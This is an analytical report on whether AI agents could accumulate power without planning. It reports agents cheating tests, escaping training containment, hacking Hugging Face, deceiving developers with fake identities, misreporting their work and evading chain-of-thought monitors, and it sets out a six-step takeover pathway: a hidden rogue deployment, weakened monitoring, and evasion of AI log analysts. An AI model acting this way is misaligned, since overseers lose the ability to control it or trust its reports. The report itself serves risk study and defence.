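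In one experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions. Each question had a bad answer, in which the model sought power, preserved itself or copied itself elsewhere. Using a sample of at most 1,000 job descriptions, the researchers predicted the highest probability of the model choosing the bad answer under any of up to 90,000 descriptions. Their predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no job description in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely choice.

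This suggests a developer could get some warning from tests in which nothing went wrong. However, the predictions covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and depended on people using the model in the same way in both. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does as an agent.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter a copy of the model so that the rare event becomes common, count how often it happens, and weight each case by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the altered copy produces the event in 10% of runs, and the original was 100 million times less likely to produce each of those outputs, the estimated rate for the original model is one in a billion.

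They tested this on two small language models, using events in short texts whose true probabilities they could work out separately. For the smaller model and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. A true rate of one in a billion could therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 60 million to one in 16 billion. Over ten million runs, the higher estimate implies a 15% chance of the event and the lower one a 0.06% chance. An agent's run is also far longer than these texts, and small errors in the weights multiply with every word.

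Both methods require someone to specify the bad behaviour in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with types of failure that have not yet appeared. It draws repeated samples of 3,000 from 4,961 coding sessions to compare its bounds on the chance of a new type with the true figure. A standard way to estimate this chance is to count the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are six such types in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new one is roughly six in 3,000, or 0.2%. That estimate could help a developer decide whether to keep testing, but it is 2,000 times as high as one in a million.

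### Copies share their flaws

The table assumes that runs are independent, which they are not. Every instance of a model has the same weights, so they share the same flaws. Many of OpenAI's agents, working separately, began looking for a way to cheat when they faced impossible tasks.

An average rate of one irreversible act per million runs could mean that every model has that rate. It could also mean that one model in a hundred has a flaw that causes such an act in one run in 10,000, while the others never cause one. In both cases, ten million runs of a single model lead to ten such acts on average. In the first case, at least one act is almost certain. In the second, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about a thousand.

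Clustering therefore makes it less likely that any incidents occur, but much worse if they do. Services that could cope with ten incidents spread over a year might not cope with a thousand in a week.

A flaw shared by every copy of a model is also easier to find and correct. In 50,000 test runs that resembled real use, testers would have a 99% chance of seeing a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 runs. The developer could then withdraw or retrain the model, removing the problem everywhere at once. OpenAI needed only one decision to withdraw the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A fix is less complete if other models have learned from the faulty one, or if people run their own copies. It may also come too late if something, such as an update to a program they all use, triggers the flaw in every copy at the same moment.

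Shared flaws can also mislead testers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which a single hidden cause determines whether each attempt succeeds. If the cause is present 1% of the time, testers who try each step separately will find a 1% success rate for each. If they then assume that the steps are independent, they will estimate the chance of completing both at 0.01%, when it is actually 1%.

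### When a failed attempt leaves something behind

Most severe acts take several steps, so the risk also depends on whether agents keep their progress after a failure. Suppose an act takes four steps, each attempt at a step has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and agents make 10,000 attempts in total. If every failure sends them back to the first step, they need four successes in a row, and their chance of completing the act is about one in 100 million. If they keep completed steps, they need only four successes in total, and their chance is about 99%.

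Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to a published test in which two of Google's early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. Under their assumptions, those failures give 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failure erases progress, but only for up to ten if progress survives.

Separate runs usually start from scratch, which supports the sceptics. But if an agent leaves behind a working password or a note about what failed, the next agent starts further along, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

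### What pooling requires

Agents can pool what they take only if they have a way to share it, their aims are compatible, and what they share lasts until another agent can use it. OpenAI's agents met all three conditions without anyone planning it. They turned a software service into a message board, they were all trying to get past the same scorer, and the findings and passwords they stored outlasted individual runs.

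Companies also create channels on purpose, such as by letting agents delegate work to one another or write to a shared file. It is harder to predict whether agents will share an aim. Agents with different tasks may cooperate if the same trick would help them all, as at Hugging Face. Two copies of the same model may have little reason to cooperate if they are bidding against each other for different customers.

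How much access agents hold at once depends heavily on how long that access lasts. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in 1,000 ends up with a password nobody meant it to have, which adds 1,000 passwords a day. If each password stops working when the run ends, and runs last an hour, agents hold about 42 at any moment. If each works for 90 days, the number rises to 90,000.

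Sceptics can argue that most acquisitions are like the 42. The run ends, the agent has no further use for its access, and no other agent knows about it. Agents also waste effort repeating each other's work. METR reports that even on the Hugging Face message board, the main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

Sceptics can add that many small permissions do not amount to a large one. A thousand passwords that each open one customer's calendar expose a lot of private appointments, but they don't let anyone shut down the company that runs the calendars. A thousand copies of the same password give no more access than one copy does.

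Some permissions give agents more power together than separately, though. Many companies require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. If one agent gains the right to enter payments and another gains the right to approve them, together they can move money that neither could move alone. The rule protects the company because two people seldom make the same mistake. Since copies of one model often do, companies that rely on such rules would need to keep the same model from filling both roles.

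Agents could therefore pool what they acquire, but this is far from guaranteed, and the harm may be limited if they share only a narrow aim, such as passing a test. The risk is greater where many copies of a model work for one organisation, share files and keep running into the same obstacle.

#### Adding up without cooperation

Agents can also push one another to take more, even if they share nothing. Suppose hundreds of companies use agents that rent computing power. One agent notices that machines are running short and reserves some it wasn't told to reserve. This worsens the shortage, so other agents do the same. Each reserves only enough to finish its own job, but together they leave a hospital unable to rent the machines it needs. The agents don't pool their machines because they are competing for them, but that competition increases the total they take.

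Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes gradual loss of control as a risk that nobody intends, that arises from interactions between many agents, and in which small causes can have disproportionate effects. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that a complex and tightly connected system can fail disastrously even when every part works as intended. Testing agents one at a time would miss such failures, so Chin recommends mapping how agents interact and modelling threats to the whole group.

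### Losses that nobody gains

In the computing shortage, the hospital loses something that no single agent gains. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, bases a theory of catastrophe on losses of this kind. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent system takes over abruptly. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that a society depends on, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

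Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals use insecure household devices to attack essential services. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same blackout.

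Minor damage can have a large effect when it weakens several safeguards. Suppose a city loses its water supply in a crisis only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of losing the water is then one in a million. If small losses raise each safeguard's chance of failure to 10%, the supply still works normally until a crisis, but the chance of losing it in one is a thousand times higher, at one in 1,000.

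Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen without any agent exceeding its permissions. Most of the harm in it comes from people who misuse AI, or from AI systems doing what their owners want. Unplanned acquisitions could contribute by exposing passwords or tying up the specialists who repair essential systems, but nothing in the 2026 cases suggests such lasting damage to power grids, courts or elections.

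One of several objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its chance to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

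Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it draws attention to connections that simpler theories ignore. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and testing the theory with simulations. Until someone does this, it is hard to know what evidence would count against her hypothesis.

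#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that may happen without any collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. In the economy, employers pay people because they need their work, and those people spend the money on what they want. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%.

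If AI systems do the work instead, that link weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Competition speeds this up, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in one area also reinforce changes in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

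Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might be richer than today but no longer decide what the economy is for. Or AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Neither outcome requires AI systems to seek power or coordinate with one another.

In one respect this is the opposite of unplanned acquisition, because companies and governments willingly grant every permission. But they can also grant permission afterwards for power that agents have already taken. For example, a company that finds its agents skipping an approval step may decide the step was a waste of time and abolish it, which authorizes the agents to keep acting without approval.

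There is little direct evidence yet about the process as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a smaller version of it in people's conversations with AI models. It counts people as disempowered when reliance on a model distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't authentically their own. Taking a model's advice doesn't count by itself. This kind of disempowerment could matter on a larger scale if people who work with AI produce results that conflict with human values but still outcompete people who work without it. More and more important work could then drift away from what people want.

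*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It raises two main doubts: people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge, and handing decisions to an AI system that truly shares human aims might be good, because it could carry out people's wishes better than they can.

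In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answers that loyal AI representatives still might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. His example is several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a truce or invent cleverer threats that make one impossible. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he is not certain which.

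The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Supporters of the argument point to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name but the monarch does not decide how to spend them. Critics reply that English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

#### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both theories, focusing mainly on resistance. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger grow but leave out feedback that would slow it. They describe societies moving towards disaster with little meaningful opposition, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different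 speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

His criticism weakens the case for a smooth decline more than the case for catastrophe. English workers did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička himself thinks that conflict over AI could cause a major breakdown before the most advanced systems arrive. Resistance also depends on people knowing what they could lose. Writers could see which jobs were at risk, but if a company's agents have collected 90,000 stray passwords, its customers won't know to object unless somebody tells them.

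## Does deployment move faster than correction?

An acquisition of power that people can notice and reverse may still do great damage if it grows faster than they respond. Speed also matters to the sceptics' fifth premise, that institutions learn from each incident. If a company always closes a hole three months after its agents find it, the company is learning, but by then it may be running different agents with wider access.

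### Growth against response

Suppose an acquisition doubles in size at regular intervals, for example because each stolen password leads to another. By the time people respond,

size at response = starting size × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Something that doubles every day will reach twice its starting size if the response takes one day and 256 times its starting size if the response takes eight days. This growth depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so something that doubles every hour will also reach 256 times its starting size if a team takes eight hours to respond.

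On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its agents five and a half hours after an alert. In a similar case in September, it took about two and a half hours. If the agents' access had been doubling daily, the quicker response would have limited its growth to 7% instead of 17%, which makes little difference. If it had been doubling hourly, the quicker response would have limited the increase to sixfold instead of 45-fold.

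A short delay can also decide whether people catch up. Suppose agents control 60 machines, the number doubles each day, and staff can clean 100 machines at the end of each day. Staff who start on the first day cut the total from 120 to 20 and finish on the second. Staff who start one day later face 240 machines and leave 140 uncleaned, then 180 and 260 on the next two days. They fall further behind until they work faster or the growth slows.

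Growth slows in practice. The July agents got from their first Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours, but the intrusion stopped growing because many runs ended and Hugging Face then cut off the remaining agents' access. Agents can also run out of machines worth taking. The formula fits best early on, when each acquisition makes the next one easier.

### How fast are the agents improving?

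AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had beaten it by December. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

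| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had planted a route into earlier networks, but not into Zero Energy. It asked the agents to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password and gave them no login details. The agents ran experiments on the hardened services, combined what they learned and built their own tools.

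The conditions favoured the agents. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

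An alert security team could catch an intruder that needs 15 hours to break in, but many companies take longer than that to notice. Air and colleagues give a median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion. In that time, an agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace could complete 15 such break-ins, one after another.

The two networks differ too much to yield a doubling time for hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a second measure. Out of the same 226 hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

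#### Are they also more inclined to overreach?

More capable agents would be less of a concern here if they were also better at staying within their limits. OpenAI tested whether models would attack tempting security systems placed around the hardest ExploitGym tasks instead of doing the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these systems in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

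Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack, without permission, software that other people depend on. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, much as the Mythos 5 agent did to real people in July.

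GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know it was in AISI's simulation, which could make its attacks less alarming. But Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. Such awareness would also make OpenAI's result less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test has reason to behave well during it. OpenAI also based its test on the incident it had just spent weeks studying, so a good score may mean that OpenAI fixed that particular failure but not the wider tendency.

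### More agents, with more access

Meanwhile, people are giving agents access to more of their lives. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

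Sign-ups overstate regular use. An agent that spends money with its owner's permission has not taken anything, but it starts with access that the agents in June and July had to find or steal. Falling prices encourage people to run more agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's and reports a better score on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost.

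The number of active Codex users rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling about every 11 weeks. If the number of runs grows at that pace, developers have to halve the rate of serious overreach per run every 11 weeks to keep the number of incidents constant. They may manage this for a while, since the rate can fall a great deal when a company repairs a faulty task or stops training agents to cheat. Growth will also slow as the market fills.

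### What OpenAI corrected, and how quickly

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements.

About three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent escaped during training. It was supposed to be offline, but it reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training, testing and the use of tools by its most powerful models.

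This response was much faster than in the spring, when agents kept using their message board for weeks after staff first saw it. But the new requirements had failed to keep a model offline. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had decided to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

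#### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it described its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported what it had done.

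Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers want an agent that keeps trying after a setback, but similar persistence led an agent to bypass the blocks on Australia's Medicare portal. Developers who want to sell their agents therefore can't fix overreach just by making them give up sooner.

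OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to keep the same underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

#### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the company's account of the new model's safety tests. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main findings, which compare the model with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale:

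- It performed about as well on most tests of alignment, including those with long tasks and tools.
- It was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work.
- It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.
- In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.
- OpenAI had expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened the containment of models in training.

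OpenAI seems to have brought the model back to roughly the standard of its predecessor while adding protection around it. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped partly because of how it reported its work, and in at least one respect GPT-6.2 Astra still reported its work worse than GPT-6 Astra did. Zvi argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and more capable models pose a harder problem. He accepts that, for now, monitors that can see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular escape attempts.

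The new model may also be more cautious in ordinary use. It may propose a next step and wait for an answer when a user's intent is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's suggested instructions tell it to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. It is right to pause there, but this depends on developers including those instructions and on the model recognising which actions are irreversible.

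OpenAI relies heavily on the added monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which probes check a model's internal activity, and suspicious cases go to increasingly thorough AI reviewers and then to people. When customers use Astra-class models, a monitor can stop an agent automatically. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that these measures add 20% to computing costs during development.

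### Did the brake work, or was the pause just short?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's safety process worked. The company's own tests found the fault before any customer had the model, and it cancelled the release on the eve of its annual developer conference. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision "a welcome sign", according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. The seven-week pause may have been long enough to correct the fault. A company that knows what is wrong and already has the underlying model might need only weeks to retrain it, so we can infer little from the length of the pause.

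Others think competition decided how long OpenAI could wait. Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the cancellation, and Jackson notes that some of OpenAI's users promised to switch. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that it is reckless to rely on rivals with every reason to hurry, especially those trying to catch up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic was days from going public and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

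The test results are stronger evidence than the timing. If OpenAI had raised its standard for release after the summer, we would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to behave clearly better than the model it replaced, but on most alignment tests it did not. This is consistent with OpenAI being willing to withhold a model that is worse than its last one, but not to wait for one that is much better. The evidence is still weak, because most of it comes from OpenAI's own tests and because better monitoring could reduce harm without changing a model's test scores.

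Withholding a product also does little to prevent incidents during internal testing. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the known incidents came largely from such testing, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. The halt in training after 20 September was more relevant to that danger, but OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November.

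### What the law requires

A company doesn't need a law to learn from its own incidents, but other companies can learn from those incidents only if someone tells them what happened. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials about the Medicare break-in.

Some reporting rules already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. CIO Dive says the company wrote it in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That clause would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face,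 the largest so far, because nobody was hurt.

A 15-day deadline would be too long to help stop an intrusion that doubles daily, which could grow more than 30,000-fold in that time. It would work much better for warning other developers about a flaw in how they train or test agents, since they have weeks or months to act.

Reporting rules also don't stop companies from releasing models. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a US Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue agents. Cohn wants government-approved regulators to verify companies' safety work, whereas AISI tests models only with developers' voluntary cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, the METR investigator, told Axios that the industry needs rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". Such rules would remove the advantage of pausing for less time than rivals.

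Opponents argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, told reporters that companies should manage the risks themselves, according to CBS News. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision gives his view some support, but it is a weaker precedent for companies with less money or less public scrutiny, which may be less able to afford cancelling a release.

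### Defenders with the same models

Better models also help the people trying to stop agents. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack by American agents. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, software that runs programs inside web browsers, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. The company planned to give defenders access to the model's advanced hacking skills before most other users.

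Whether this is enough depends on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so defenders gain only if they speed up by a larger factor than the intruders do. If AI cuts a company's response time from eight days to one, but also cuts the doubling time from one day to three hours, the intrusion still grows to 256 times its starting size before the company responds.

Human response may be the slowest part of correction. On 20 September, responding took about ten times as long as raising the alert, so even instant detection would have shortened the total by only about 9%. OpenAI has good reason to use monitors that stop an agent automatically, since they could save far more time. But it warns that they will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. If that happens often, customers will want OpenAI to loosen them.

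A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but the repair protects a hospital only after someone installs it, and old equipment may have no repair available. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take offline any systems they can't scan, repair or monitor. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, since they trail the best commercial models by four to six months. No developer will be able to pause or withdraw those downloadable models, so defenders have a head start of only about four to six months, roughly the time AISI took to build Zero Energy.

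## Could a foothold inside an AI company grow into a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has made the most detailed argument that acquisitions like those of July 2026 could end in catastrophe. Her argument begins inside an AI company, where agents work closest to the newest models and the computers that run them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the core of it from her essay of late August. She explained it at greater length in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

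The argument has six steps:

1. Agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, meaning a group of agents that runs on its computers without human knowledge or permission.
2. They weaken the monitoring and security systems that would find them.
3. The company trains newer and stronger models, and the rogue deployment draws them in.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the rogue deployment effectively controls the company and the development of its future models.
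5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models.
6. The rogue deployment is then in a position to take control by force.

Cotra worries more about a foothold inside an AI company than about a copy that escapes to outside machines. An escaped copy has to find hardware, but a developer already has a huge supply, which agents could use if they got an employee's credentials.

### What "more than 50% of the way" means

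Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far agents' aims and achievements had moved, not estimating the probability of a takeover. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days. She thinks another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running.

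She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be *capable* of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. Some readers took this as a prediction of a takeover in that time, but her estimate covers only the first step. She expanded the essay on 30 August to explain how she thought a takeover might follow.

She also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that she could not rule out that agents already had this ability, because nobody has good upper limits on what they can do. A dramatic improvement in the company's security would change her estimate. AISI's December result with GPT-6.2 Astra makes the estimate more plausible, although breaking into a network with no human defenders is a different task from staying hidden from them for months.

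Even an agent halfway to takeover might be very unlikely to complete it. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26%. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. A takeover could start at any of several companies and with any of many groups of agents, but these chances are not independent, since all of them need governments to become dependent on AI.

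### Which steps need a plan?

| Step | How it could happen without a plan | What seems to need one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rogue deployment | Agents start more agents to help with a task, and nobody stops them | Keeping it hidden for a long time |
| 2. Weaker monitoring | Agents get around whatever blocks their next action | Working out how people might find them, and preventing it in advance |
| 3. Newer models join | A new model comes across old messages, tools or credentials | Changing a model's training to make it loyal |
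| 4. The company hands over work | Managers do it to save time and money | Nothing |
| 5. Governments become dependent | Officials do it to keep up with rivals | Nothing |
| 6. Taking control | An opening appears as dependence grows | Keeping control once people resist |

The first step needs little planning. The July agents had limited budgets and could not create more agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to create more, it would have posted the method on the message board and the agents would probably have used it. The extra agents would have had no tasks of their own, so they could have spent their whole budgets on cheating. The agents would have gained computing power without setting out to, because all of them would still have been trying to pass the test.

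Agents may have had the opportunity to gain a foothold inside OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Patel, quoted in Platformer, thinks the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment at some point after 12 July. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. Cotra does not know what the agents could have done with the cluster, but she notes that they drew a lot of attention and that OpenAI shut them down quickly.

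Weakening a company's monitoring for months would be much harder to do without a plan, because agents would have to predict what people would look for. As far as METR could tell, the July agents dealt with a security check only when it blocked their next move.

However, companies may make a rogue deployment easier to hide. They increasingly use AI to read the records of other AI agents, and these AI analysts make many ordinary mistakes. Cotra points out that if a rogue deployment misled an analyst into leaving out something important, staff might assume the analyst had just been careless again. An analyst that left out the same information by accident would hide the deployment equally well.

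Patel thinks copies of one model, working on similar tasks, are so alike that if one joins a conspiracy, the rest probably will as well. He used to expect a secret shared by hundreds of agents to leak, since a single agent reporting the others would be enough to end a conspiracy. He changed his mind after METR found that none of the July agents had told a human. The similarity between copies weakens a safeguard that works fairly well against human conspiracies, which is the chance that a member will report the others.

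People take the fourth and fifth steps for their own reasons, much as in the gradual disempowerment scenarios. Those scenarios don't require anyone to be waiting to exploit the dependence, but here a rogue deployment would already be inside the company that everyone had come to depend on.

### Can an aim outlast the run that started it?

The argument depends on the assumption that agents that began by trying to get a high score could end up pursuing an aim that lasts for months or years. None of the July agents was going to run that long. If their aims ended with their runs, a rogue deployment would be a nuisance that stopped once it had served its purpose.

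The July agents already had longer time horizons than earlier agents. According to Cotra, a typical reward hack a year before took minutes, while these agents pursued projects for days and started some that might have taken weeks. They also improved their internet access because it might be useful for many projects, before they knew exactly how they would use it.

The agents' budgets may have kept their horizons from being even longer. Cotra says they constantly considered how much budget they had left and what they could finish before submitting an answer. A rogue deployment would have no such limit if it could take whatever computing power it needed. If it were instructed to find a way to pass the hacking test, and the task was impossible, it would never finish, so staying in operation and getting more resources would always help. The agents' short-term aim would then have become a long-term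 one, though they would still be trying to achieve the same thing.

This undermines one of the main reasons for expecting unplanned acquisitions to stay small. Barak and Edelman argued that training on short tasks gives agents no reason to care about later ones. But an agent with no interest in later tasks can still have a long horizon if its present task never ends. A company can fairly easily prevent this for tasks that people set by limiting every run, but it can't limit runs it doesn't know about.

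#### Inheriting a project

An aim can also outlast a run when other agents take it up. The July agents built easier versions of the programs they had to break into, but never got the test to use them. Cotra reads OpenAI's account as saying that agents running a different model succeeded on 19 July, after finding the earlier agents' messages, and she suspects they got the idea from those messages. If so, the project continued under new agents and a different model, although no agent had arranged that.

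Agents passed on habits in the same way. METR traced how personal mailboxes spread on the July message board. An agent created the first one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, because the board had become too crowded. Other agents began to set up mailboxes that day, and at least one wrote in its chain of thought that it was copying the convention. When a later group of agents rediscovered the board, they also began signing their messages as earlier agents had.

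Conventions like these spread because they are useful. Instructions to recruit new agents or keep a project going could spread too if agents found them useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further, describing the July agents as able to "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping", according to Platformer. The evidence for that is less clear. The agents did take on new projects, but most still served the original aim of passing the test.

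#### Selection without foresight

Cotra thinks a rogue deployment that began by helping agents cheat could evolve into one whose task was to perpetuate itself. Selection could produce this result even if no agent valued survival.

Imagine 1,000 groups of agents running without permission. In ten of them, the instructions happen to tell each agent to start a successor before it stops. Each week, half of the ordinary groups end, but only 5% of the self-renewing ones do. After ten weeks, about seven groups are left, and six of them are self-renewing. An investigator who found one of those six might reasonably conclude that it was trying to survive.

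The figures are invented, and nobody has documented anything like this among AI agents. Selection would take months and require many groups that differed from one another, and the July message board lasted less than two weeks. Selection also favours groups that last, and those groups may have no interest in governing a country. It could therefore explain why a rogue deployment persists, but not why its agents would try to control anything beyond the machines they needed.

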